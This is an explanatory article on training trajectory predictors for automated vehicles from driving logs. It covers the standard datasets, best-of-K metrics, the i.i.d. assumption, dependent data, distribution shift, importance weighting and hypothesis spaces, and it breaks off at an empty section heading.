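# Trajectory predictors trained on driving logs: the i.i.d. assumption and distribution shift in deployment

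## How a trajectory predictor is trained from driving logs

A trajectory predictor is a model that takes the recent motion of road users around a vehicle, usually with a map, and outputs the paths they may follow over the next few seconds. An automated vehicle needs these forecasts because braking and steering take time, so a car that responds only to a cyclist's current position will often respond too late. Engineers first wrote predictors by hand, as rules about how people drive. Most predictors today are neural networks that engineers fit to driving logs, which are recordings of real traffic made from a vehicle, a drone or a fixed camera.

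In *Long-term Traffic Scene Prediction via Polynomial Representations in Autonomous Driving*, Yao (2026) explains that the predictor usually sits between perception and planning in the vehicle's software. Perception turns signals from cameras, radar and lidar (a laser scanner that measures distances) into a list of tracked objects. The predictor uses this list and the map to forecast how the objects will move. Planning software then chooses a path for the automated vehicle, called the ego vehicle, treating the forecasts as constraints. Some newer systems replace this chain with one network that runs from sensor input to planned path, but Yao notes that the competitive designs typically keep prediction as an explicit intermediate step.

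The input for each road user is a short record of its position, heading and velocity, usually sampled ten times a second, plus a type such as car, cyclist or pedestrian. The map gives lanes and crosswalks as sequences of points and lists, for each lane segment, the segments that lead into and out of it. The output is usually K possible paths for each road user, each with a probability, and K is often six. A predictor needs more than one path because a car approaching a junction may go straight on or turn, and its last few seconds of motion often fit both. As *Towards Metric-Agnostic Trajectory Forecasting* (2026) explains, many current networks output the K paths directly, while others output a separate probability distribution over positions for each future moment.

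### From a recording to a training example

Two public datasets are standard test beds for this work. *Argoverse 2* (Wilson, Qi and colleagues, 2023) introduced a dataset of 250,000 scenarios from the fleet of Argo AI, a self-driving company. A scenario is one example cut from a log, with a few seconds of history, the map, and the future that followed. *Large Scale Interactive Motion Forecasting for Autonomous Driving* (Ettinger, Cheng and colleagues, 2021) introduced the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, which holds about 576,000 scenarios from vehicles run by the robotaxi company Waymo. Each dataset covers six US cities, and *A Generalizable Physics-guided Causal Model for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Driving* (2026) lists Waymo's six.

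| | Argoverse 2 | Waymo Open Motion Dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Scenarios | 250,000 | about 576,000 |
| History | 5 s | 1.1 s |
| Future to predict | 6 s | 8 s |
| Cities | Austin, Detroit, Miami, Palo Alto, Pittsburgh, Washington, D.C. | Detroit, Los Angeles, Mountain View, Phoenix, San Francisco, Seattle |

One encounter that Ettinger and colleagues illustrate is a good example to follow through the training process. A car waits to turn until a pedestrian on the crosswalk has finished crossing.

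A Waymo vehicle uses its sensors to record whatever traffic it happens to be near. The log also includes the vehicle's own path, as *Can the Waymo Open Motion Dataset Support Realistic Behavioral Modeling?* (2025) points out, so every scenario in the dataset shows traffic with a Waymo vehicle in it. Sometimes a person was driving that vehicle and sometimes the software was, and the data don't label which, according to *Motion*, Waymo's documentation page for the dataset.

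After the drive, software at the data centre turns the lidar recording into tracks. A detector proposes a box around each object in each lidar frame, a tracker links the boxes of one object from frame to frame, and a refinement network corrects the boxes in each finished track. Because the software works from a complete recording, it can use later frames to work out where the pedestrian stood in an earlier one. Ettinger and colleagues checked the resulting boxes on five recorded segments and found them about as accurate as boxes drawn by people. A moving vehicle cannot use later frames. *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* (Wang, Lavoie and colleagues, 2025) criticises the usual benchmarks for assuming clean input, since a predictor on the road has to work with the errors of live perception.

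Waymo's dataset contains 103,354 segments of 20 seconds each. Ettinger and colleagues cut each training segment into overlapping 9.1-second windows, which start at 0, 2, 4, 5, 6, 8 and 10 seconds. Each window has ten samples of history, one of the present and eighty of the future. The encounter for which a segment was selected occurs near the 10-second mark, so one meeting of a car and a pedestrian yields several different examples. In the window that starts at 2 seconds, the present is second 3 and the encounter is still several seconds away, while in the window that starts at 10 seconds, the present is second 11 and the car may already be turning.

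Both companies selected the scenarios they published from much larger stores of recordings, searching for turns, lane changes, crowded scenes and close encounters. They did this because most driving is uneventful, and a network could score well on it by extending every car's motion in a straight line. They also chose which road users to mark for prediction. Waymo marks up to eight tracks per scenario, preferring objects that do not travel straight at constant speed. *Scenario-based Evaluation of Prediction Models for Automated Vehicles* (2022) puts the marked tracks at about 7% of all tracks in the dataset. Argoverse 2 marks one "focal" track per scenario, chosen because it scores highest on a set of rules for interesting motion, along with other tracks near the ego vehicle.

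During training, the network receives the history and the map and outputs its paths for the waiting car. The training program compares these paths with what the car did in the next eight seconds, computes the error, and adjusts the network's parameters slightly to reduce it. It repeats this over hundreds of thousands of scenarios, usually going through them many times. Nobody has to annotate what the driver intended, because the recording shows what the car did next. Wilson and colleagues say that such data "self-label". This is the main reason logs are so useful. Once software can do the tracking, another thousand hours of driving provides another thousand hours of training examples with little human labour.

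Each scenario contains only one future, which complicates training. Suppose half of the drivers in some situation turn left and half turn right. A network that must predict a single path, and is penalised for its squared distance from the true one, does best with a path down the middle that no driver takes. Ettinger and colleagues avoided this by having their baseline networks predict six paths and computing the error from only the closest one. One path can then specialise in left turns and another in right turns, without a penalty for whichever turn did not happen. Designers usually add a second training term that teaches the network to assign a high probability to the path that came closest.

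### Scoring a prediction

The standard scores follow the same best-of-K logic. Write $y_t$ for the true position at future time step $t$, and $\hat{y}_{k,t}$ for the position on the $k$-th predicted path. The average displacement error (ADE) of a path is its mean distance from the truth over all $T$ time steps, and minADE is the ADE of the best path:

$$\text{minADE}_K = \min_{k}\; \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \lVert \hat{y}_{k,t} - y_t \rVert$$

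The final displacement error (FDE) is the distance at the last time step only, and minFDE is the smallest FDE among the K paths. Researchers average both scores over all the road users they evaluate. The miss rate is the share of cases in which no predicted path comes within a set distance of the truth. In Argoverse 2, this distance is 2 metres at the end of the path. Waymo's benchmark allows larger errors for fast traffic and at later time steps. At eight seconds, a predicted path for a fast car may be off by up to 3 metres sideways and 6 metres lengthwise.

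To illustrate the scores, suppose a car approaches a junction at 9 metres per second and brakes gently, so that it has covered 8, 14 and 18 metres after one, two and three seconds. A predictor outputs three paths.

| Predicted path | Probability | Error at 1 s, 2 s, 3 s | ADE | FDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: keeps its speed | 0.7 | 1.0, 4.0, 9.0 m | 4.7 m | 9.0 m |
| B: brakes a little less than it really did | 0.1 | 0.2, 0.8, 1.8 m | 0.9 m | 1.8 m |
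| C: turns left | 0.2 | 0.0, 1.0, 5.0 m | 2.0 m | 5.0 m |

Path B is closest, so minADE is 0.9 metres and minFDE is 1.8 metres, which is below the 2-metre threshold for a miss. The forecast is decent by these scores, but the predictor put 70% of its confidence on path A, and a planner that relied on path A would expect the car to be 9 metres further along than it was. Paths A and C do not affect the scores. minADE would still be 0.9 metres if one of them went through a building and the other hit the ego vehicle.

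This is the main weakness of best-of-K scoring, and it is hard to fix completely because the recording doesn't show whether path C was implausible or a reasonable path that the driver happened not to take. A score that penalized every path except the true one would also penalize the predictor for justified uncertainty.

Published results show how much the choice of K matters. On the Argoverse 2 leaderboard of December 2022, BANet, which won that year's challenge, missed in 19% of cases when all six of its paths counted. When only its most probable path counted, it missed in 60%, and its average final error rose from 1.36 to 4.61 metres. Ettinger and colleagues found that minADE keeps improving as a network is allowed more guesses, and the review *Recent Advances in Multi-Agent Human Trajectory Prediction* (2025) warns that errors at large K can be deceptively low.

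Some newer scores take the probabilities into account. *Recover to Predict* (2026) reports a version of minFDE with an added penalty based on the probability of the best path. Path B would score poorly on it because its probability is only 10%. Waymo's benchmark includes mean average precision, a measure borrowed from object detection that penalises confident paths that miss. In tests by Ettinger and colleagues, mean average precision stopped improving at three guesses for the shorter horizons and at six for the eight-second one. These measures are better, but they still compare the forecast with only the one future that happened.

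A distance in metres also doesn't measure how much an error matters. *Risk-Aware Vehicle Trajectory Prediction Under Safety-Critical Scenarios* (2024) observes that when two road users are very close, the same error can occur with or without a collision. Wilson and colleagues report that a simple baseline method had a minFDE of 1.31 metres for pedestrians and 5.87 for cars, but only because pedestrians move slowly. They note that a small error about a pedestrian can matter more than a large one about a car. The scores above also treat each road user separately, so they don't penalise predictions in which two cars drive through each other.

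*Learning Multiple Probabilistic Decisions from Latent World Model in Autonomous Driving* (2024) sorted Waymo's scenarios by route shape and classed 59% as straight and 25% as stationary, even though the dataset had been searched for interesting scenes. A network can therefore improve its average performance while getting worse at rarer maneuvers such as U-turns. Waymo's mean average precision partly guards against this by giving equal weight to eight path shapes.

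### Withheld scenarios and what they stand for

A large network can come close to memorising its training examples, so a low error on them is weak evidence that it will predict well in new scenarios. Dataset makers therefore divide the scenarios into three sets before training begins. Developers fit the network to the training set and use the validation set to compare versions and decide when to stop training. The test set provides the final score, and what happens next in its scenarios is withheld from developers. Waymo's public test scenarios, for example, end at the moment from which the network must predict, and teams submit their predicted paths for scoring.

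Wilson and colleagues split Argoverse 2 at random, with 200,000 scenarios for training and 25,000 each for validation and testing. The scenarios do not overlap in time but may well overlap in space, and according to the dataset's documentation, many may come from the same intersection. Ettinger and colleagues instead split Waymo's segments 70/15/15 by recording date and vehicle, so everything one vehicle recorded on one day is in the same set. The same location can still appear in more than one set, because another vehicle, or the same one on another day, may have passed it.

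Treating a test score as a forecast of performance on the road requires the i.i.d. (independent and identically distributed) assumption. Under this assumption, all examples, including future ones, are drawn at random from a single source that never changes, and no draw affects any other. Throws of a die are like this. For driving, the training scenarios, the test scenarios and every scene the vehicle will meet in service would all have to be drawn at random from the same enormous store of traffic scenes. The test scenarios would then be a fair sample of future scenes, and statisticians could put limits on how far the test error is likely to stray from the error in service.

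Distribution shift is any difference between the source of the training data and the source of later data. Researchers call a scene in-distribution if it comes from the same source as the training data and out-of-distribution if it doesn't. Cities can differ in this way. Wilson and colleagues report that motorcycles and mopeds are 15 times as frequent in Miami as in wintertime Detroit. People also behave differently in the two cities, so what a network has learned about pedestrians in one might not hold in the other. Even on familiar streets, a recording differs from live traffic because recorded drivers cannot react to how the ego vehicle acts on its forecasts.

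A random split makes the test scenarios resemble the training scenarios, even if the roads where the predictor will be used are different. Wang and colleagues describe every dataset, however large, as a narrow snapshot of real behaviour. Neither Argoverse 2 nor the Waymo dataset includes streets in Boston, Naples or Mumbai. On withheld Argoverse 2 scenarios, the best of one predictor's six paths ends an average of 1.36 metres from the true position. That is a real achievement in the six American cities the dataset covers, but it doesn't measure how accurate the predictor would be on streets outside the logs.

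## What the i.i.d. assumption promises and how driving logs break it

A developer can measure a predictor's miss rate in recorded scenarios, but the vehicle will drive through scenes that nobody has recorded. Statistical learning theory relates the miss rate in recorded scenarios to the miss rate in new ones, and its best-known results depend on the i.i.d. assumption.

Write $x$ for everything the predictor receives about a scene, meaning the recent motion and the map, and $y$ for the future that followed. The theory assumes a fixed probability distribution $p(x, y)$, which describes how often each combination of scene and future occurs. It also needs a loss, which is a penalty for a bad prediction. The miss indicator $\ell(h(x), y)$ will do: it equals 1 if predictor $h$ misses and 0 otherwise. The true risk of $h$ is its expected loss:

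$$R(h) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim p}\big[\ell(h(x),y)\big]$$

With this loss, the true risk is the miss rate that the predictor would have over an endless supply of scenes from $p$. Nobody can compute it, because nobody knows $p$. The empirical risk is the miss rate on $n$ recorded scenarios:

$$\hat{R}(h) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(h(x_i), y_i)$$

Empirical risk minimisation means choosing the predictor with the lowest empirical risk from a set $H$ of candidates. Network training approximates this rule. It uses distances in metres rather than the number of misses because a tiny change to the network's parameters usually leaves the number of misses unchanged, so that number doesn't show how to adjust the parameters.

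### How many scenarios are enough

Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014), in *Understanding Machine Learning*, derive the required number of scenarios by combining Hoeffding's inequality with the union bound. The inequality concerns a single predictor that somebody fixed before drawing any scenarios. Under the i.i.d. assumption, each scenario works like a toss of a biased coin that comes up "miss" with probability $R(h)$, and the empirical risk is the share of misses in $n$ tosses. Hoeffding's inequality limits how often this share strays from the true probability by more than $\varepsilon$:

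$$P\big(|\hat{R}(h) - R(h)| > \varepsilon\big) \le 2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$$

For an $\varepsilon$ of 0.01, or one percentage point, the right-hand side is 0.27 with 10,000 scenarios and 0.04 with 20,000.

Training doesn't fix the predictor in advance, though. It compares candidates on the scenarios and keeps the one that missed least. If a million candidates face the same scenarios, some will do well by luck, and empirical risk minimisation tends to pick exactly those. The union bound deals with this. It is the rule that the probability of at least one of several events is no greater than the sum of their probabilities. Adding up Hoeffding's limit over all $|H|$ candidates gives

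$$P\big(\text{some } h \in H \text{ has } |\hat{R}(h) - R(h)| > \varepsilon\big) \le 2|H|e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$$

Let $\delta$ be the chance of failure that the developer will accept. Requiring the right-hand side to be at most $\delta$ and solving for $n$ gives

$$n \ge \frac{\ln(2|H|/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

For a million candidates, $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\delta = 0.05$, this comes to 17.5 divided by 0.0002, or about 87,500 independent scenarios. With that many, there is at least a 95% chance that all million measured miss rates are within one percentage point of the true ones. In that case, the candidate with the lowest measured miss rate has a true miss rate at most two points above that of the best candidate, because its measured rate can be up to one point too low and the best candidate's up to one point too high.

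The required number of scenarios $n$ grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates, so a thousand times as many candidates would require only about 34,500 more scenarios. By contrast, doubling the precision by halving $\varepsilon$ quadruples $n$. The formula can be used without any knowledge of traffic because it holds for any distribution $p$, provided that $p$ stays fixed and the scenarios are independent draws from it.

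For neural networks, the bound is far too loose to use. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David suggest a rough count of the functions such a model can represent: if a computer stores each of $d$ parameters in 64 bits, the model has at most $2^{64d}$ possible settings. For a small network with a million parameters, the formula requires about 220 billion independent scenarios. With as many scenarios as the Waymo dataset has, it allows the true miss rate to differ from the measured one by 620 percentage points, which rules out nothing. The bound is this loose because it has to hold for every possible setting at once, including settings that no training run would reach.

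A withheld test set avoids this problem. The developer has already fixed the network, so Hoeffding's inequality is sufficient and the margin of error doesn't depend on the number of parameters. A margin of one percentage point at 95% confidence requires about 18,400 scenarios. With the Argoverse 2 test set, BANet's measured miss rate of 19% is within 0.9 points of the true rate at the same confidence. If the organisers score a thousand finished networks on that set, the union bound widens the margin only to about 1.5 points.

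But this argument depends on the i.i.d. assumption as much as the training bound does. Withholding scenarios from the developer prevents them from choosing a predictor that happens to do well on those scenarios, but it doesn't make the scenarios independent draws from the scenes the vehicle will encounter.

### Many windows from few drives

von Luxburg and Schölkopf (2008), in *Statistical Learning Theory*, call independence a "rather strong" assumption. They consider it safe for a collection of handwritten digits from many different people. As an example of dependent data, they mention training examples that come from overlapping windows of one sequence. Driving logs are data of this kind. The Waymo windows that start at seconds 4 and 5 of a segment share 8.1 of their 9.1 seconds.

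Older freeway recordings are a more extreme case. Researchers have long used a recording of the US-101 freeway in Los Angeles from the public NGSIM collection. It covers 45 minutes of traffic, according to *Multi-Modal Trajectory Prediction of Surrounding Vehicles with Maneuver based LSTMs* (2018). *The Importance of Balanced Data Sets* (2020) reports 5,930 vehicles on roughly 640 metres of road and 91.3 hours of tracks, which is about 55 seconds per vehicle. A developer who starts a new eight-second window every second would get about 48 examples per vehicle and about 285,000 in total, all from the same 640 metres of road and the same 45 minutes.

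Drone datasets have a similar structure. *Toward Unified Practices in Trajectory Prediction Research on Drone Datasets* (Westny, Olofsson and Frisk, 2024) proposes a standard way to cut eight of them into scenarios, which are allowed to overlap to get as many as possible. For rounD, a set of roundabout recordings, this procedure yields about 199,500 scenarios from only about 13,400 road users. Since a road user can be the target of one scenario and a neighbour in others, each one contributes about 164 trajectories on average. The test portion has 18,599 scenarios. If the scenarios were independent, that would be just enough for a margin of one percentage point, but at the same ratio of scenarios to road users, they come from only about 1,250 road users.

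Researchers take care to keep near-copies of training examples out of the test set. Westny and colleagues keep each road user in one portion of the data, *A Dynamic Scene Interaction Reasoning Framework for Scene-level Lane-Change Intention* (2026) does the same for groups of connected trajectories, and *Evolutionary Physics-Informed Temporal Fusion for Lane-Change Intention Prediction* (2025) separates whole recording locations. This removes a serious source of inflated scores, but the test windows still depend on one another. If the predictor predicts a cautious driver's motion poorly in one window, it will probably do so in the next. Windows from one drive also share weather and traffic density, and windows from one junction share its layout and signal timing.

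Survey statisticians have the same problem when they interview several members of one household, and they correct for it with a number called the design effect. Suppose that each drive contributes $k$ windows, and that the outcomes of any two windows from the same drive have correlation $\rho$. The variance of the measured miss rate is then larger than it would be for independent windows by the factor

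$$1 + (k-1)\rho$$

Dividing the number of windows by this factor gives the effective sample size, the number of independent windows that would measure the miss rate equally well.

An illustrative log has 100,000 windows, 50 from each of 2,000 drives, with a correlation of 0.3 between misses on the same drive. The actual correlation depends on the predictor and the log. If the predictor misses in 10% of windows, this correlation means that after one miss on a drive, any other window from that drive has a 37% chance of a miss. The design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.3 = 15.7, so the 100,000 windows estimate the miss rate about as precisely as 6,400 independent ones would. The 95% margin of error around the 10% miss rate grows from 0.2 to 0.7 percentage points.

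| Drives | Windows per drive | Windows in total | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 50 | 100,000 | about 6,400 |
| 2,000 | 100 | 200,000 | about 6,500 |
| 4,000 | 50 | 200,000 | about 12,700 |

Cutting the same drives into twice as many windows barely increases the effective sample size, which cannot exceed the number of drives divided by the correlation, here about 6,700. The correlation between more densely cut windows would probably also be higher than the value used in the table. Doubling the number of drives doubles the effective sample size. The number of scenarios in a dataset is therefore a poor guide to how much evidence it contains, and the number of separate drives, days and places is a better one.

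The design effect describes variance, so replacing $n$ with 6,400 in Hoeffding's inequality would be a heuristic, not a proof. A stricter method treats each drive's average miss rate as one observation. If the 2,000 drives are independent, Hoeffding's inequality applies to them directly and gives a margin of 3 percentage points. For 100,000 independent windows, the margin would have been 0.4 percentage points.

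### Dependence that fades with time

The strict method assumes that drives are independent and makes no use of the variety within a drive. An intermediate method applies to mixing sequences, in which dependence fades so that two moments far enough apart are nearly independent. The coefficient $\beta(a)$ measures how much dependence remains between points $a$ steps apart.

The standard argument goes back to work by Yu in 1994, and *Contrastive learning of strong-mixing continuous-time stochastic processes* (2021) gives a plain account of it. Cut the sequence into $2\mu$ consecutive blocks of $a$ steps each and look at every other block. The blocks that were skipped act as gaps, so the remaining $\mu$ blocks are almost independent, and the ordinary theory works on them with $\mu$ as the sample size. *Uniform Risk Bounds for Learning with Dependent Data Sequences* (2023) quotes the bound that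 Mohri and Rostamizadeh obtained this way. For the miss indicator, it holds with probability at least $1-\delta$ for every predictor in $H$:

$$R(h) \le \hat{R}(h) + 2\mathfrak{R}_\mu + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta')}{2\mu}}, \qquad \mu = \frac{n}{2a}, \qquad \delta' = \delta - 4(\mu-1)\beta(a)$$

The term $\mathfrak{R}_\mu$ measures how well the candidates can fit random noise and takes over the role of $\ln|H|$. It is zero for a single predictor fixed in advance.

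Suppose one vehicle drives for 28 hours, a new window starts every second of its log, giving about 100,000 windows, and dependence dies out within five minutes. Then $a$ is 300 and $\mu$ is about 167. Even for a single fixed predictor, the margin is about 9 percentage points, and the bound applies only if $\beta(300)$ is below roughly 0.00008.

So the theory recovers a guarantee of the same form, but with a much smaller effective sample size. The guarantee also depends on a coefficient that is often unknown and hard to estimate from the data, as *Uniform Risk Bounds for Learning with Dependent Data Sequences* notes. *Generalization for slowly mixing processes* (2023) proves a bound in which the time dependence takes to fade adds to the required sample size instead of multiplying it, but the bound requires a stronger form of mixing and a very small training error on nearly all examples. *Generalization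 bounds for mixing processes via delayed online-to-PAC conversions* (2024) covers learning methods that choose their predictor partly at random. None of these results shows how quickly dependence fades in a particular driving log.

Dependence between observations from the same place may not fade with time, since a vehicle that returns to a junction after a month will find the same lanes. Whether this matters depends on what the developer wants to conclude. If a shuttle will only ever serve ten junctions, a thousand passes through each one provide a thousand useful observations. But if the developer wants to learn about junctions in general, the sample contains only ten, however many times the vehicle drove through them. Similarly, the US-101 recording covers many drivers but only one stretch of freeway.

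### When the mix of scenes changes

The mixing bounds above still assume that every example comes from the same distribution. More independent drives from the same streets don't help if the vehicle will be used on different ones. To see what can change, split the distribution into two factors:

$$p(x, y) = p(x)\,p(y \mid x)$$

The factor $p(x)$ describes how often each scene occurs, and $p(y \mid x)$ describes what road users do next in that scene. In covariate shift, $p(x)$ changes but $p(y \mid x)$ does not, so the vehicle meets a different mix of scenes but people in any given scene behave as they did in the logs. In concept shift, $p(y \mid x)$ changes, so people behave differently in scenes that look the same to the predictor. Real deployments can involve both. *How Does Traffic Environment Quantitatively Affect the Autonomous Driving Prediction?* (2023) found obvious differences in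 recorded motion across six intersection datasets, for example in the distribution of headings, so at least the mix of scenes varies from place to place.

Covariate shift can double an error rate without any change in the predictor or in anyone's behaviour. For example, a predictor might miss in 2% of scenes on straight roads and in 20% of scenes at unprotected turns, where a driver has to cross oncoming traffic without a green arrow. If 5% of the logged scenes are unprotected turns, its miss rate in the test is 0.95 × 2% + 0.05 × 20% = 2.9%. In a district where unprotected turns make up 20% of scenes, it is 0.80 × 2% + 0.20 × 20% = 5.6%. Covariate shift can also lower the miss rate, to 2% on a route without unprotected turns.

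The mix also affects which predictor a developer would choose. A second candidate, B, might be slightly worse than the first on straight roads but much better at turns.

| Predictor | Straight roads | Unprotected turns | Overall, 5% turns | Overall, 20% turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | 20% | 2.9% | 5.6% |
| B | 3% | 10% | 3.4% | 4.4% |

Empirical risk minimisation on the logs picks A, but B would be better in the new district. Collecting more scenarios with the old mix would only make the developer more confident in A.

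### Importance weighting

If only the mix has changed, it is possible to correct for it. Importance weighting multiplies the loss on each logged scene by the ratio of its frequency in deployment to its frequency in the log:

$$w(x) = \frac{p_{\text{deploy}}(x)}{p_{\text{log}}(x)}$$

In the example, unprotected turns get a weight of 0.20/0.05 = 4 and straight roads get a weight of 0.80/0.95, or about 0.84. Out of 10,000 logged scenes, predictor A misses in 100 of the 500 turns and 190 of the 9,500 straight scenes. The weighted count is 100 × 4 + 190 × 0.84, or about 560 misses per 10,000. This is the 5.6% miss rate that A would have in the new district, and the developer can calculate it without recording any future trajectories there.

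*A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (Kimura and Hino, 2024) shows why this works in general. Averaging the weighted loss over the log multiplies it by $p_{\text{log}}(x)$, which cancels the denominator of the weight and leaves the average loss under $p_{\text{deploy}}(x)$. The last step requires $p(y \mid x)$ to be the same in the log and in deployment, so the correction is exact under covariate shift. A developer can also minimise the weighted empirical risk during training, and would then choose B.

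Weighting becomes unreliable when important scenes are rare in the log. Suppose only 10 of the 10,000 logged scenes are unprotected turns. Each needs a weight of 200, and the estimate depends heavily on what happened in those ten. A common formula for the effective sample size of weighted data divides the squared sum of the weights by the sum of their squares. It gives about 6,800 for the earlier example and about 250 for this one. In a synthetic experiment, *Mandoline* (2021) found that when the two distributions overlapped very little, a standard form of weighting could be less accurate than no correction at all. *Robust Covariate Shift Prediction with General Losses and Feature Views* (2017) notes that the known guarantees for finite samples require the average squared weight to be finite, and that in practice it often isn't.

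The weights are also uncertain, because the developer has to estimate the ratio from real scenes, which combine dozens of positions and speeds with a map rather than falling into two labelled types. Kimura and Hino report that these estimates become much worse as the distributions move apart, which is when the correction matters most. One remedy is to raise every weight to a power between 0 and 1. With a power of one half, the weight of 200 becomes about 14. The weighted estimate then fluctuates less but becomes biased.

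Weighting cannot do anything about scenes that the log doesn't contain. If $p_{\text{log}}(x)$ is zero, the ratio is undefined, and there is no logged example to multiply. Fang, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Generalizing Importance Weighting to A Universal Solver for Distribution Shift Problems*, proved what follows. When the logged distribution covers everything that occurs in deployment, the weighted risk equals the true risk. When it doesn't, the weighted risk is always lower than the true risk, for any loss that is always positive. (The miss indicator can be zero, so for it the weighted risk is lower whenever the predictor misses in some of the absent scenes.)

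For example, suppose that 2% of scenes in a new city involve trams, that the logs come from cities without trams, and that the predictor misses in 5% of ordinary scenes and 60% of tram scenes. The true miss rate is 0.98 × 5% + 0.02 × 60% = 6.1%. Even with perfect weights, the estimate would be 4.9%, because the logs contain no tram scenes to weight. The estimate is dangerously low, and nothing in it reveals the error. In practice, very rare scenes cause the same problem, because they are likely to be missing from the logs too. A log of 100,000 independent scenes has about a 90% chance of containing no example of something that occurs once in a million scenes.

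Fang and colleagues illustrate the consequences for training with a simple classification task in which the points lie in four squares, but the training data come only from the two on the left. Weighted training also did well on the right under one arrangement of the classes, but failed completely there under another. Their own method works in both, but it trains directly on a few labelled examples from the missing squares. For the tram city, this would mean recording what happens around trams there. *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers* (2021) describes the same limit in medicine, where reweighting can correct for a shortage of women in a study only if the study includes some.

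### When people behave differently in the same scene

Weighting cannot correct for concept shift, even if the logs contain every scene. Suppose a car approaches a crosswalk without signals while a pedestrian waits at the kerb. This scene is equally common in the logged city and the new one, but 80% of drivers stop in the first and 30% in the second. A predictor that outputs only its most probable path will predict a stop, which is wrong in 20% of cases in the logged city and 70% in the new one. Because the scene is equally common in both, its weight is exactly 1, and the weighted estimate of the error rate in the new city remains 20%. No other set of weights based on $x$ can fix this, because such weights leave the logged stopping rate within the scene at 80%. The developer needs recordings of what drivers in the new city do next, since recordings of the scenes alone would not reveal the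 difference.

Best-of-K scores can hide a concept shift entirely. A predictor with six paths might include one where the car stops and one where it drives through. Its miss rate could then be the same in both cities, even if it assigns an 80% probability to stopping in a city where only 30% of cars stop. A planner that relied on this probability would wrongly expect most cars there to stop.

How companies select scenarios can also introduce a concept shift. Kimura and Hino explain that weighting can undo a biased selection if the chance of selecting an example depends only on $x$. If a company kept every crowded scene and one in a hundred quiet ones, weights of 1 and 100 would restore the original mix. But a search for turns and lane changes may select scenarios by what a car went on to do, which is part of $y$. Among cars that approach a junction in exactly the same way, those that turned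 are then more common in the dataset than on the road. A network trained on this dataset would learn to expect too many turns, and weights that depend only on the approach could not correct this.

Whether a developer faces covariate shift or concept shift depends partly on what the predictor can observe. Suppose drivers brake earlier on wet roads and the input $x$ contains no information about the road surface. When the rainy season comes, cars with the same recorded motion on the same map start to behave differently, which is concept shift with respect to that input. If the developers add road wetness to $x$, the same change becomes covariate shift, because wet scenes are more frequent but drivers behave in them as they did before. Weighting can then help if some of the logged drives took place in the rain.

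## The hypothesis space of a predictor and what the logs leave undecided

A predictor trained on logs without trams still outputs paths for a tram. Those paths depend on which functions the predictor can represent and on how training selects among the functions that fit the logs.

The hypothesis space of a predictor is the set of functions from observed scene to predicted future that its design can represent. Training searches this set, written $H$ in the bounds above, for a function with low error on the logged scenarios. Often many functions fit those scenarios equally well, and whatever makes a learner select one over the others is its inductive bias. Leaving a function out of the hypothesis space is the strongest form of inductive bias, since no amount of data can then make training select it. Initial parameter values and input scaling are weaker forms, which only make some functions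 easier to reach.

### From constant velocity to raw points

The smallest hypothesis space in use contains a single function, the constant-velocity model, which predicts that each road user will keep its current speed and direction. It has no parameters to fit, so it can't overfit a small log or improve with a larger one. If a car travelling at 12 m/s brakes at 2 m/s² for three seconds, it covers 27 metres, while the model predicts 36.

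Car-following models describe how drivers adjust their speed to the vehicle ahead. A widely used one is the Intelligent Driver Model. For a car with speed $v$ that is a gap $s$ behind its leader and closing in at speed $\Delta v$, it gives the acceleration as

$$\dot v = a\left[1-\left(\frac{v}{v_0}\right)^4-\left(\frac{s^*}{s}\right)^2\right], \qquad s^* = s_0 + vT + \frac{v\,\Delta v}{2\sqrt{ab}}$$

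The Intelligent Driver Model has five parameters: the desired speed $v_0$, the time gap $T$, the minimum gap $s_0$, the maximum acceleration $a$ and the comfortable braking rate $b$. The simulated car stays in its lane whatever their values, so turns and lane changes are outside the hypothesis space.

Kinematic models restrict how a vehicle can move but not why it does so. The bicycle model treats a car as one front wheel and one rear wheel, a distance $L$ apart. The speed and the steering angle $\delta$ determine how the position and the heading $\theta$ change:

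$$\dot x = v\cos\theta, \qquad \dot y = v\sin\theta, \qquad \dot\theta = \frac{v\tan\delta}{L}$$

A neural network can supply the acceleration and steering. The car can then brake and turn in many patterns, but it cannot slide sideways.

A polynomial path is even less restricted. Yao writes each coordinate of a six-second path as a polynomial of degree six in time, which takes seven coefficients per coordinate, or 14 numbers in total. A network that outputs raw points, ten per second, needs 120 numbers for the same path. Many leading predictors are transformers, networks that learn which parts of a scene to relate to one another. Their inputs and outputs are raw points, so they can produce almost any path, including physically impossible ones that copy measurement noise.

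| Design | What determines a path | Motion it cannot represent |
|---|---|---|
| Constant velocity | the current state alone | braking, turning |
| Intelligent Driver Model | 5 parameters and the vehicle ahead | turns, lane changes |
| Bicycle model with a network | acceleration and steering over time | sliding sideways |
| Polynomial of degree six | 14 numbers | jitter from one sample to the next |
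| Raw points for six seconds | 120 numbers | none |

The size of the hypothesis space affects the error in two ways. Let $R^*$ be the lowest risk that any function could achieve, and $\hat h$ the predictor that training returns. Then

$$R(\hat h) - R^* = \underbrace{\min_{h\in H} R(h) - R^*}_{\text{approximation error}} + \underbrace{R(\hat h) - \min_{h\in H} R(h)}_{\text{estimation error}}$$

The approximation error comes from excluding good functions from the hypothesis space, and more data does not reduce it. The estimation error comes from choosing a function based on a finite log. It falls with more data and usually grows with the size of the hypothesis space, as the finite-class bound suggests. Parameter counts are only a rough guide to the estimation error, because networks with more parameters than training examples often predict well on withheld scenarios.

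Very small hypothesis spaces don't contain human driving. A constant-velocity model gets it wrong when people brake for red lights, edge into gaps, or slow down to let others merge, which is when a planner most needs a forecast. Polynomials are a much milder restriction. When Yao fitted them to eight-second vehicle tracks in the Waymo data, the average error was 3.7 centimetres lengthwise and 1.6 centimetres sideways. The best networks have much larger prediction errors, tens of centimetres even for the closest of six predicted paths. A few fits were off by more than a metre, and Yao traced these to timing and tracking faults in the recordings.

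### Two rules that fit the same log

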